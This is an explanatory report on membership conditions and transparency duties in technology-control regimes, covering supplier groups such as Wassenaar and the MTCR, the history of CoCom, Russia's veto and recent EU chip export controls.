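# Membership Conditions and Transparency Duties in Multilateral Technology-Control Regimes

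## What a technology-control regime is and why a state would join one

A technology-control regime is a standing arrangement among states to limit the spread or use of a technology. Some regimes are treaties, and the best known are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. Others are informal groups of exporting governments that agree on common rules and apply them through their own national laws. Most of the technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and some ingredients of chemical weapons also go into ordinary industrial products. Governments therefore mostly try to keep trade going while keeping the technology out of weapons programmes, so they need to know who is buying it and for what purpose.

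A technology-control regime has to settle who may belong, what its members must disclose and what outsiders cannot get. These decisions depend on each other, because a state that opens its trade records or factories to others will usually want something in return, such as access to goods that outsiders cannot buy. It is hard to establish whether this exchange explains why states have accepted disclosure duties, partly because people use the same words for quite different arrangements.

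### Treaties and supplier groups

Any state can join the three treaties named above by ratifying or acceding, and existing parties have no vote. Membership can therefore become very wide. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) counts 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Once a state joins, the treaty binds it in international law, and in some cases a permanent international body checks whether the state complies.

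Supplier groups are looser. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, a teaching unit, describes them as neither treaties nor legally binding agreements. Members make every decision by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Their main product is a control list, the agreed list of items whose export needs a licence. A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government, which alone decides. If the government refuses, it alerts the other members through a denial notification, in case the buyer tries to place the same order in another country. The groups also have "catch-all" rules, which let a government require a licence for an unlisted item that seems likely to end up in a weapons programme.

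There are four main groups.

| Supplier group | Founded | Subject | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | 1975 | Nuclear material, equipment and technology, and related dual-use items | 48 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Materials, equipment and technology for chemical and biological weapons | 42 countries and the European Union |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | 1987 | Missiles, drones and other uncrewed systems that could deliver weapons of mass destruction | 35 |
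| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and related dual-use goods | 42 |

Three of these figures come from the groups themselves: the Nuclear Suppliers Group's (2026) slides, presented in May 2026, the Australia Group's (2026) chair's statement, issued in June, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), issued in December. The MTCR figure, 35, appears in *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation, and in *Multilateral Export Control Regimes*, a web page of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

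All four regimes have grown since they began. The NSG and the MTCR each started with seven members and the Australia Group with 15. Most of the growth came in the 1990s and early 2000s, and it has largely stopped since the 2010s, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. India, the Australia Group's newest member, joined in 2018 (Australia Group, 2025). The regimes' memberships overlap heavily. In *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Brockmann (2019) counted 30 states that belonged to all four, most of them Western industrialised countries. China belonged only to the NSG, and India to every group except the NSG.

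Some states, usually called adherents, apply a group's rules without belonging to it. The MTCR recognises four: Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. Albania and Montenegro declared adherence to the Australia Group in 2025, the first states to do so since Kazakhstan ten years earlier. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges all states, even those with no interest in any of the groups, to control exports that could help anyone acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

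### Entry conditions, conditions of supply and trade bans

Regimes put pressure on states by three means, which differ in whom they reach.

An entry condition is something a state must do before the members admit it. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, for instance, must belong to the NPT, the MTCR and the Chemical Weapons Convention or act in accordance with them, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The conditions can be flexible. According to the MTCR's *Membership* page, members "tend to consider" whether the applicant would strengthen non-proliferation, whether its commitment will last, and whether it has legally based export controls and enforces them. An applicant could satisfy all of this and still be rejected, since the members are not obliged to admit it. Entry conditions also have no effect on a state that does not want to join.

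A condition of supply is a requirement that a buyer must accept before it can receive a controlled item, whether or not it belongs to the regime. The oldest example here is Article III.2 of the NPT (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), which forbids parties to provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. Safeguards are the system by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The treaty did not specify which equipment counts, so fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to decide. This group, the Zangger Committee, still exists alongside the NSG. In 1992 the NSG went further and required buyers of its most sensitive items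 to have safeguards on all their nuclear material, not only on what they imported. Most buyers will never join the NSG, but a country that wants to buy a reactor from an NSG member must still accept inspectors.

A trade ban against outsiders is a treaty rule that forbids parties to trade certain goods with non-parties. The ban targets a state's decision to stay out of the treaty. An ordinary buyer cannot satisfy it sale by sale, as it could a condition of supply, so the buyer's state normally has to join to escape the ban. The leading example is the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer, whose trade ban may have created a tipping point, a number of members beyond which each remaining outsider does better by joining.

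According to the MTCR, its guidelines do not distinguish between exports to members and to outsiders, and membership gives nobody a right to another member's technology. Governments decide each licence on the risk they see in the buyer, so they may approve an export to an outsider with a good record and refuse one to a member. Critics and supporters alike still often describe supplier groups as if they operated trade bans. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), an article in a Malaysian newspaper, describes the members as working together to block outsiders' access to advanced defence technology, which may be a fair account of how some members use their licences.

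### What members disclose, and to whom

Transparency duties vary just as much. The lightest is reporting among members. In all four groups governments tell each other which licences they have refused, and in the Wassenaar Arrangement they also report some of the licences they have granted for transfers to outsiders. The reports support what officials call a "no undercut" policy. If one member has refused a sale, another will not approve the same sale without first consulting it. (Wassenaar has a weaker version, in which a member that goes ahead has only to inform the one that refused.)

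Nobody audits these reports, and nobody outside the group sees them. Brockmann notes that members need not share everything they know, and that they often give information only to close allies when they consider it too sensitive for particular fellow members. He cites a 2002 report by the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that many NSG members did not share even basic information and that some denial notifications arrived late or never. Secure electronic systems have since solved part of the problem, but members are still reluctant to confide in rivals.

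A declaration is a more demanding duty than a denial notification. It is a state's formal statement of its relevant facilities, stocks, activities or transfers, and under the nuclear and chemical treaties it goes to an international body with its own staff. Others can then test what the state has declared. A declaration also discloses facts about the state itself, whereas a denial notification is mainly about the foreign buyer who asked for the goods.

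Inspection goes furthest because outsiders come and look. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can send inspectors to any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, for routine visits or to follow up allegations. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and reports its findings to its board. The board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which, unlike the IAEA, can impose sanctions. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can suspend some of a member's rights and privileges, as they did with Syria after it had used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process. Wasil and colleagues point out that, without one, the Soviet Union was able to run a secret biological weapons programme while party to the treaty, and the world learned of it from defectors.

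These duties place very different burdens on states. A denial notification takes an official some time and may offend a customer. An inspection can reveal industrial or military secrets to people who were looking for something else, and this risk creates the trade-off between transparency and security. Any claim that states accepted transparency in exchange for access should therefore specify the kind of transparency. The supplier groups, where talk of exclusive access is most common, ask members only to report to one another.

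### The decision to join

The simplest account of why a state joins is a comparison of two quantities. Let *B* be the benefits of being inside, *C* the cost of the duties that come with membership, and *O* what the state can get by staying outside. The state joins if

*B* − *C* > *O*.

Suppose membership gives a state access to controlled technology worth 100, the duties take away 30 of that value, and the state could still obtain goods worth 40 as an outsider. Joining leaves it with 70 and staying out with 40, so it joins. With the other figures unchanged, it would prefer membership until the duties took away 60 or the goods it could obtain as an outsider were worth 70.

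If a supplier outside the regime starts selling comparable technology without conditions, and the outside value rises to 80, the state stays out because membership is worth only 70 to it, even though the regime hasn't changed. To persuade the state to join, the members would have to reduce the burden of the duties below 20 or add benefits worth more than 10. They could also try to bring the new supplier into the regime. Officials in these groups are aware of the problem. Brockmann reports that in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an item's availability from non-members counts against adding it to the control list. He singles out China's growing capabilities in emerging technologies as a reason this criterion matters more than it used to.

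Exclusion can also raise a state's outside value. The Star describes the Wassenaar Arrangement as a driving force behind China's push for self-reliance in defence technology. If a state like the one in the example responds to exclusion by building its own industry, and this adds 5 a year to its outside value, the advantage of joining is gone after six years. The threat of exclusion may then work best early on, and prolonged use weakens it. How fast this happens will depend on the technology, and a newspaper's account of Chinese motives is weak evidence for any particular speed.

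The example has so far assumed that only members get the valuable access. Suppose that adherents get it too. Of the 30 that the duties take away from a member, let 20 come from running export controls to the group's standard and 10 from reporting to fellow members and answering their questions. An adherent loses only the 20, so it ends up with 80. A member ends up with 70 plus whatever a seat in the group is worth, and a state that does neither ends up with 40. The state will adopt the rules, but it will join only if the seat is worth more than 10. The prospect of losing access still gives the state a reason to run the export controls, but no longer a reason to take on the reporting duties. A regime that wants disclosure as well as good controls would have to ask adherents for it or offer members something that adherents cannot have.

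If every state had access on the same terms, whether or not it applied the rules, the outside value would be 100, and access would give states no reason to join or adhere. The MTCR's guidelines, read literally, are closer to this than the usual description of the regime as a closed club suggests, although an exporting government that weighs the risk of each sale will presumably be more willing to sell to a buyer with sound controls of its own.

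Brockmann lists prestige, influence over the control lists and participation in the information exchange as benefits of membership. Customs services need to know how smugglers currently operate in order to catch them, and only members receive that intelligence. Treaties offer other inducements, such as the IAEA's help with peaceful nuclear energy. There is also some evidence that membership improves access to technology. Brockmann observes that India joined three of the four groups within a few years and also improved its standing as an export destination, above all with the United States. But the two countries were drawing closer for other reasons in those years, so this one case cannot establish whether membership contributed to the improvement.

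In this inequality, *C* should include only the duties that a state would not otherwise bear. Resolution 1540 already requires every state to have export controls, so joining a supplier group probably adds less of a burden than it did before 2004. For a state that sells the technology, *O* also includes the sales that membership would restrict. Brockmann notes that China and Israel, which along with the United States were the main exporters of military drones, stayed out of the MTCR, and he says that suppliers choose to remain outside partly to avoid restrictions on their exports and criticism of them. Denying goods to such a state puts little pressure on it, because it already makes them.

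### Consensus and the closed door

The inequality describes what the applicant wants. In a supplier group, the existing members must also want the applicant to join, and each has a veto. Admission therefore becomes harder as the group grows. Suppose each member has a 98 per cent chance of accepting a given applicant, independently of the others. A group of seven, the MTCR's original size, would admit the applicant 87 per cent of the time. A group of 35, its present size, would admit it 49 per cent of the time. Real governments do not decide independently, since allies tend to move together, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

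A late applicant faces further disadvantages. The early members wrote the rules and the control list to suit themselves. Any member can block an application for any reason, and a neighbour or rival may already be a member. A member can also hold out for a concession on an unrelated matter. Even sympathetic members have reason to hesitate, because a larger and more varied group takes longer to agree and its members may confide less in one another. The argument for admitting more states is that controls work only if nearly everyone applies them, including small states whose ports the goods pass through. Brockmann sees a standing conflict between these two aims. He also warns against assuming that like-minded members agree easily, since even the Australia Group has often found it difficult to reach consensus on applications.

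A list of non-members is therefore poor evidence of which states want to join. A state that has not joined an open treaty has chosen not to, but a state outside a supplier group may have either not applied or applied and been vetoed, and the public record often does not show which. For example, the Wassenaar chair's statement of December 2025 mentions that members reviewed the progress of membership applications but does not name the applicants.

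Removing a member is even harder. If expulsion needs consensus, as other decisions do, a member can block its own removal. The Wassenaar Arrangement chair's December 2025 statement lists both Russia and Ukraine as members, nearly four years after Russia's full-scale invasion, and does not otherwise mention Russia. The Australia Group, to which Russia does not belong, recorded in June 2026 that its members had discussed concerns about Russian chemical and biological weapons activities. The two groups deal with different weapons, but the most likely reason for the difference is that Russia can veto what the Wassenaar Arrangement publishes and has no veto in the Australia Group.

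Members who cannot remove a blocking state can act without it. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the European Commission referred in January 2024 to reports that Russia had blocked new Wassenaar controls on emerging technologies. In May 2025 the EU's member states confirmed that they had accepted commitments to control such items anyway, and the EU added them to its own list, including quantum computers and very powerful chips. Controls adopted this way apply only in the countries that chose to take part, and Russia keeps its seat and its veto.

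## CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement: entry by consensus and reports on exports

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom members could block one another's sales, but under the less strict Wassenaar Arrangement that replaced it, members can only tell one another about their sales, usually after the decision has been made.

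### CoCom's vetoes and American pressure

CoCom grew out of informal meetings after the Second World War, at which American and European officials drew up lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet Union. According to *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014), their main aim was to contain Soviet expansion, and the lists became tools of economic warfare that denied communist states advanced technology in general. CoCom had no founding treaty. By the end it had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland.

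A CoCom member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country had to ask the others for an exception. All of them had to agree, so any one member could block the sale. This rule favoured members that wanted to keep the existing restrictions.

The members also had to stop goods from being diverted through one another's territory, so they used import certificates. A French firm buying a listed American machine, for example, promised the French government that it would bring the machine into France and not re-export it without permission. The government recorded this promise in a certificate, which the American exporter needed to get a licence. When the machine arrived, French customs could issue a delivery verification, which went back to the American authorities. These documents showed that the machine had reached France, but not what happened to it afterwards.

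The United States pressed its allies to take part. The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, usually called the Battle Act after its congressional sponsor, threatened to end American aid to any country that knowingly let strategic goods go to the Soviet bloc. The cut-off was meant to be automatic for arms and nuclear materials. The president could continue aid in cases involving other goods if ending it would harm American security, and presidents repeatedly did so. The threat presumably also weakened as western Europe recovered and needed less aid.

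Neutral countries could hardly join a Western embargo committee, but section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act allowed the United States to give non-members that adopted comparable controls much the same licensing treatment as CoCom members. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) name six "cooperating countries" when CoCom ended: Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland. Their position was roughly that of an adherent. The policy suggests that the prospect of access can persuade countries to adopt export controls without becoming members, although these six also had their own reasons to stay on good terms with Washington.

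CoCom could enforce little by itself, as the best-known breach of its rules shows. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. A more precisely cut propeller makes less noise, so the submarine is harder to track. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the control systems. The companies had described the equipment to their governments as simpler than it was, so the committee never received a request for an exception.

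An employee of a trading company involved in the deal eventually told CoCom about it. The Japanese authorities at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials and acted only under American pressure. After the affair became public in 1987, Japan and Norway took action against the companies and tightened their export laws, and the US Congress temporarily barred the offending firms from the American market. The extent of the damage is uncertain because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines were in use. CoCom had no inspectors to discover the sale and no power to punish it, so it relied on an informant, national courts and the size of the American market.

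### From an embargo to an arrangement

The end of the Cold War left CoCom without a target. Its members agreed in November 1993 to close it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, though they kept applying its lists nationally until they had a successor. The six cooperating countries joined the talks on a successor at that point. According to NTI's history of the arrangement, the American and Russian presidents had decided at a summit in April 1993 to work together to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market. Russia joined the negotiations in September 1995, along with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, three months before the agreement to establish the new group.

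Russia was a founder of the Wassenaar Arrangement and had a veto from the beginning. The first plenary, in April 1996, broke off because the participants could not agree on everything. They reached agreement in July, by which time they numbered 33, and the new lists and reporting rules took effect that November.

The founding text of the Wassenaar Arrangement says the arrangement is not directed against any state. Its purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms and related dual-use goods. A non-binding 1998 paper lists questions to help members recognise these accumulations, such as whether a state is buying more weapons than it is likely to need. Two governments could answer those questions differently about the same buyer. CoCom's members, by contrast, knew which states their embargo targeted, which probably made it easier to accept a veto over their own companies'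 sales.

### Who may join

The founding text lists the factors that members consider when a state applies:

- whether it produces or exports arms or industrial equipment;
- whether it uses the Wassenaar lists as a reference for its own controls;
- whether it follows the policies and lists of the other supplier groups, and adheres to the NPT and the chemical and biological weapons conventions;
- whether its export controls are fully effective.

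Members added the question about the Wassenaar lists in 2003. The text presents these as factors to take into account, "inter alia", so members may weigh others too. A firmer summary that the members agreed in 1998 says that a state "must" be a producer or exporter, maintain the right policies and have effective controls. Under either text, a single member can veto an applicant that meets the criteria. The US Department of Commerce's *Members and Criteria for Membership* notes that the group has no observer category, so there is no trial stage.

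The producer criterion makes sense for a group of suppliers, but it gives a state with a busy port and little industry a weak claim to join. Members seem to read the criterion generously, since Malta and Luxembourg both belong. Even so, the group has added only India since January 2015, when it had 41 members.

### What members report

Members can share general information, such as what they know about another country's weapons projects, the companies that buy for those projects and the routes the goods take. The founding text suggests topics for this exchange but sets no deadline. The specific duties, which do have deadlines, all concern trade with non-members.

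| What a member reports | Detail | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries of arms in eight categories, from battle tanks to small arms | Quantity and recipient state, plus model and type except for missiles and their launchers | Every six months |
| Refused licences for items on the general dual-use list | Totals, with the item, destination country and reason | Twice a year |
| Refused licences for sensitive and very sensitive items | Each refusal separately, with the names of the buyer and any intermediaries, the stated use and the reason | Preferably within 30 days, at most 60 |
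| Licences granted, or transfers made, for sensitive and very sensitive items | Totals, with the item, quantity and destination country | Twice a year |
| Approval of a sensitive or very sensitive sale that another member refused in the past three years | Notice to all members that the licence has gone ahead | Preferably within 30 days, at most 60 |

The sensitive and very sensitive items form two annexes to the dual-use list. Members promise "extreme vigilance" over the very sensitive items but apply their own national conditions. The United States turned this promise into law by excluding these items from several licensing exemptions, with limited exceptions for exports to the European Union, Japan and Canada. It also passed part of the reporting duty on to companies by requiring them to report exports of sensitive items to countries outside the group, according to a US guidance page archived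 in 2008, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*.

The last row of the table is the group's version of the "no undercut" policy. Suppose one member refuses on 1 March to let a company sell a sensitive laser to a buyer in an outside country. That member has until 30 April to tell the others. On 1 June a second member licenses an essentially identical sale. It has until 31 July to notify every member, and by then the buyer may already have the laser. The first government can complain, but the rules don't give it a chance to object beforehand. If the item were only on the general dual-use list, the second government would not have to send a notice.

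Members must report far more detail about refusals than about sales. When they refuse a licence for a sensitive item, they give the buyer's name and address, but they report granted licences only as part of a total for each destination country. This suits governments that want to warn one another about suspicious buyers without exposing their own companies' customers to competitors. However, members cannot use the regular reports to check whether a particular approved sale was wise. They can ask for more information through diplomatic channels, but the exporting government can decline.

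A member also has some discretion over which decisions to report. It must report a refusal only if the reason for refusing is relevant to the group's purposes, and it judges that relevance itself.

### What the rules leave out

The Wassenaar Arrangement has no inspection system. Its small secretariat in Vienna has no authority to visit factories, open shipments or audit licensing offices, and members need not declare their own production or stocks. The founding text describes the exchange of information as voluntary, while the Arrangement's *About Us* page states that members "are required to report". Both descriptions are fair, because the commitments are political and carry no legal penalty.

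Under Wassenaar's founding text, a refusal by one member does not oblige the others to refuse similar sales, so a sale can proceed despite disagreement that would have stopped it under CoCom. Disagreement among Wassenaar members also keeps new items off the control list, which leaves trade in them free unless governments impose their own controls.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement treat their discussions and the information they exchange as privileged diplomatic communication. They publish the control lists, guidelines on good practice and a short statement after each annual plenary. The published material therefore shows which lasers need a licence, but not how many such lasers members sold or to whom.

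Even the central commitment to control everything on the lists came with a reservation. A footnote to the founding text, still there in 2014, records that Russia and Ukraine regard the dual-use list as a reference list to help in selecting goods. France shared that reservation until 2009.

Membership doesn't guarantee favourable treatment as a buyer either. The European Union has a standing authorisation that lets exporters ship many dual-use goods to trusted destinations without individual licences. National Law Review's list of these destinations includes Iceland, which is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, but not South Korea, India or Turkey, which are members. At least in this scheme, access depends on how far the European Union trusts a destination, and Wassenaar membership is neither necessary nor sufficient.

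### Russia's veto and the controls adopted around it

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several accounts have blamed Russia for blocking new controls. *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Akin, claims that Russia has "consistently vetoed additions" to the list. *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), from the trade publication WorldECR, gives a similar account and cites a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. Because the deliberations are confidential, outsiders cannot count the vetoes or check which proposals they stopped.

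The members have still agreed on changes to the lists, however. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reports only that work on the lists "progressed", but that plenary was the first since 2019 because of the pandemic, so Russia may not have caused all of the delay. The chair's statements on 2023 outcomes (2023) and 2024 outcomes (2024) both report that members updated and improved the lists. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, in December 2025 the members revised entries including those on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems that they no longer considered militarily significant.

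The EU's latest control list suggests which changes members can still agree on. It combines changes agreed in the supplier groups with the EU's own additions, and National Law Review distinguishes the two. Many of the agreed changes loosen controls on industrial goods. The general power threshold for one common class of industrial lasers rose from 1 to 2 kilowatts, and rechargeable battery cells now need a licence only above 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350. The EU's own additions include the new restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. This pattern fits a selective Russian veto, since Russia has little reason to oppose looser limits but good reason to oppose new ones on technology it wants. However, members would have relaxed some outdated entries anyway, so the pattern alone does not prove obstruction.

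The EU has now expanded its control list twice. The first round, in 2025, covered chips with a "total processing performance", a measure of peak computing power, of at least 6,000. In April 2026, member states told the European Commission that they had accepted further commitments, and the enlarged list took effect on 20 November 2026. It extends to data-centre chips scoring between 1,600 and 6,000 if their density, the score divided by the relevant chip area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. A data-centre chip with a score of 3,000 and an area of 500 square millimetres has a density of 6 and needs a licence. With an area of 600, its density would be 5, and this rule would not cover it. The update also adds machines used in the most advanced form of chip printing, including equipment for inspecting the masks that carry the circuit patterns.

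It is somewhat unclear whether these controls belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, which relays the Commission's announcement, says EU states accepted the extra commitments "within" the arrangement. National Law Review places them outside the arrangement's consensus decisions. Both accounts can be correct if some members made commitments to one another without the agreement of all 42. The wording matters because EU law lets the Commission add items only where member states have accepted international commitments. The Parliament and the Council can still object.

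The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan also introduced national controls on quantum computers and other emerging technologies during 2024. The American rules exempted many exports to countries with equivalent controls from individual licensing, an inducement much like the one Washington offered neutral countries during the Cold War. Norway copies the EU's list into its own regulations and will probably adopt the latest additions, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026).

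South Korea is harder to classify. In September 2026 it added advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to its list as part of about 80 updates. *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026), a summary by the law firm Yulchon, attributes all the updates to the four supplier groups. If that is right, the groups' members agreed to some of these controls by consensus. But the firm may have used the groups' names loosely for commitments that only some members made.

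As of early December 2026, the Wassenaar Arrangement's latest published plenary statement was from December 2025, and its membership had not changed since then. South Korea held the chair for 2026, the group's thirtieth anniversary year, and the next plenary was due that December.

### The argument over Russia's seat

Russia exports arms and dual-use goods on a large scale, which is one reason to keep it in the Wassenaar Arrangement. As a member, it has promised to report arms deliveries and refused licences, and it would have no obligations to the group if it left. The value of that promise depends on whether Russia keeps it, and no one has the authority to check. But other governments can compare its reports with their own intelligence, so they may learn something even from an incomplete report.

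Russia's membership may also help the group's standing with countries that would not copy a Western embargo list. György Molnár, the head of its secretariat, told a conference on the arms trade in August 2026 that the lists were "a public good", open to any country, member or not. His speech, *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), also mentioned regular discussions with 45 partner countries. A government that wants to avoid taking sides may find it easier to adopt a list that both Washington and Moscow have approved. That is plausible, but the number of countries in these discussions does not show it, and the lists could remain popular for their technical quality even if Russia left.

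The strongest objection to Russia's presence is that it receives other members' denial notifications. For a sensitive item, a notification goes to every member and names the buyer, the intermediaries and the stated use. Russia obtains restricted goods through companies in third countries, so these notices could show it which of those companies other governments have begun to suspect. Members can withhold information or share it only with allies, as Brockmann found they already did before the war, but this makes the exchange less useful to everyone else.

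Russia's membership also creates a gap in the reports, because the formal duties cover only exports to non-members. The rules don't require a German authority to notify anyone when it refuses to license a sensitive machine for a buyer in Russia, but they would if Russia left. The gap probably does little harm among EU countries, whose sanctions already prohibit, with some exceptions, the sale of listed dual-use goods to Russia. It matters more for members that have not imposed such sanctions.

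The controls adopted outside the group limit the harm done by the veto, which weakens the case for forcing Russia out. However, exporters may then face a different list in each country. An earlier attempt at common lists failed partly for this reason. Evans recounts that the 1909 Declaration of London sorted goods into those that navies could seize in wartime and those they could not, but let each state move items to a stricter category. During the First World War, nearly all trade ended up in a stricter category. Today's additions are narrower and the governments making them coordinate closely, so a similar collapse is unlikely. But a member left out of the coordination has less reason to treat the common list as the standard.

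Russia is unlikely to consent to its own removal, so the other members would probably have to leave and found a new group. CoCom's members did something similar in 1993, but all 17 of them agreed to it. This time, states that still trade extensively with Russia, such as India, might prefer to stay in Wassenaar. The founders would also have to decide whether to keep the consensus rule, which would again let any member that later fell out with the rest block new controls.

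## The Missile Technology Control Regime: giving up missiles to gain membership

The Wassenaar Arrangement asks applicants to run good export controls. For entry to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the United States also expected several states to give up missiles of their own, and some did. These cases can help show whether the prospect of membership changes what a state builds, as well as what it sells. They are hard to interpret, however, because most of these states had other reasons to give up their missiles.

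### The threshold

The seven founders announced the regime in April 1987, after talks that began in 1982, to limit the spread of missiles that could carry a nuclear weapon. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reprints an account of how a Pentagon working group chose the payload and range that would define such missiles in 1983. A specialist at a US weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to develop would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg, and the group settled on 500 kg. The group based the range on Korea, the most compact region where such missiles might appear. Planners there would want launchers well behind the front line to reach targets well beyond it, which required a range of about 300 km.

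Rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km fall into Category I, along with major parts such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets. Classification depends on what the system could do, so a missile advertised as carrying 400 kg over 350 km still belongs in Category I if it could carry 500 kg over 300 km.

Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer*, members apply a "strong presumption to deny" Category I exports, whatever their purpose. A government may approve one on rare occasions if the buyer's government promises not to modify, copy or resell the item without consent. The exporting government also takes responsibility for ensuring that the buyer uses it as stated. Members may never export factories for making Category I systems. Governments judge Category II exports case by case; these include less sensitive parts and other complete missiles that can fly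 300 km, regardless of payload.

Space launchers are in Category I too. A rocket that puts a satellite into orbit uses much the same stages, engines and guidance as a long-range missile, so a state could develop a missile under cover of a space programme. The guidelines state that they are not intended to impede space programmes that could not contribute to weapons delivery, but nearly any launcher could contribute to it. An American export regulation of the early 1990s therefore listed India's satellite launchers alongside its Agni and Prithvi missiles.

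This made exclusion a disadvantage even for a government with no interest in long-range missiles, because it might still want to launch its own satellites or sell launches to others, and the members controlled many of the parts it would need. Experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1993) thought American restrictions mattered more for missile technology than for computers, because missile technology was not widely available elsewhere.

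### American terms for new members

In September 1993 the Clinton administration announced its conditions for supporting a state's membership. According to the White House's *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy* (1993), applicants had to subscribe to non-proliferation standards, enforce effective export controls and "abandon offensive ballistic missile programs". The published summary made no exceptions, but in practice Washington applied the missile condition only to Category I systems, and only to states that the NPT does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states. Russia, for example, joined in 1995 without giving up its arsenal. The condition was American policy and never became a rule of the regime, but the United States could veto any applicant that failed to meet it.

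In return, the administration offered to consider exports to members' peaceful space-launch programmes case by case, though it would not support launchers in countries outside the regime. But it also said that it would not encourage new launcher programmes, even in member states. Van Diepen, a former senior American non-proliferation official, writes in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* that the United States generally exported only to the European and Japanese launch programmes, which it had supported before 1987. A new member was therefore unlikely to receive American rocket parts.

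Membership did bring protection from American sanctions. A 1990 law, codified as *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*, requires the president to penalise foreign companies that knowingly trade in controlled missile goods for missile programmes in countries outside the regime. A company that sells a Category II item loses missile-related US government contracts and export licences for two years. A company that sells a Category I item loses all US government contracts and all licences to buy American arms for at least two years. If the sale substantially helped an outside country's missile programme, the United States also bans imports of the company's products. The president can waive the penalties on national security grounds.

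The US sanctions law uses "MTCR adherent" to mean members and some non-members that have reached an understanding with the United States. It exempts sales that an adherent's own laws authorise and sales to a buyer in an adherent country. In 1992, when neither Russia nor India belonged to the regime, the United States sanctioned the Russian space company Glavkosmos and India's space agency over a sale of rocket engines. Both countries are now members, so the law would no longer apply to the same sale. Joining therefore protects a state's own exporters and the foreign companies that supply it.

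Congress narrowed the exemption for outsiders in 1999. Under the amended U.S. Code, a country that reaches an understanding with the United States after 1 January 2000 must specifically agree not to make such exports, or the United States may still impose sanctions. Members did not have to meet this requirement, so the change gave outsiders a stronger reason to seek full membership.

### What six entrants gave up

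| Country | Joined | What it gave up | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1993 | The Condor II, a missile designed to fly about 1,000 km | A civilian space programme |
| South Africa | 1995 | A space launcher that could have served as a long-range missile | Its smaller missiles |
| Brazil | 1995 | Plans for military missiles in Category I | Its satellite launcher |
| Ukraine | 1998 | A contract to supply turbines for an Iranian nuclear power station | Scud missiles and a space-launch industry |
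| South Korea | 2001 | Missiles that could carry 500 kg further than 300 km | Missiles up to that limit |
| India | 2016 | None of its missiles | Nuclear-capable missiles and satellite launchers |

The later entrants gave up less. India, which has nuclear weapons but is not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, did not have to meet the missile condition at all. The United States seems to have relaxed its terms when it particularly wanted a country to join.

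Argentina's air force had developed the Condor II with Egyptian and Iraqi backing and European technology. President Carlos Menem's government abandoned it in 1991, two years before the American policy, which therefore cannot explain the decision. Menem wanted to bring the armed forces under civilian control after a series of mutinies. He was also trying to repair relations with Washington and London, and the United States had pressed him hard over the missile. Domestic politics and the new foreign policy were probably the main reasons, and membership was a modest reward.

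Sanctions are a more plausible cause in South Africa. The United States penalised the state arms company, Armscor, in 1991, and the South African government ended the launcher programme in 1993. But by then the government had dismantled its nuclear weapons, so it had little to put on a long-range missile. Its war in Angola had ended, white minority rule was ending, and the launcher had poor commercial prospects. Sanctions may have hastened a decision the government would have reached anyway.

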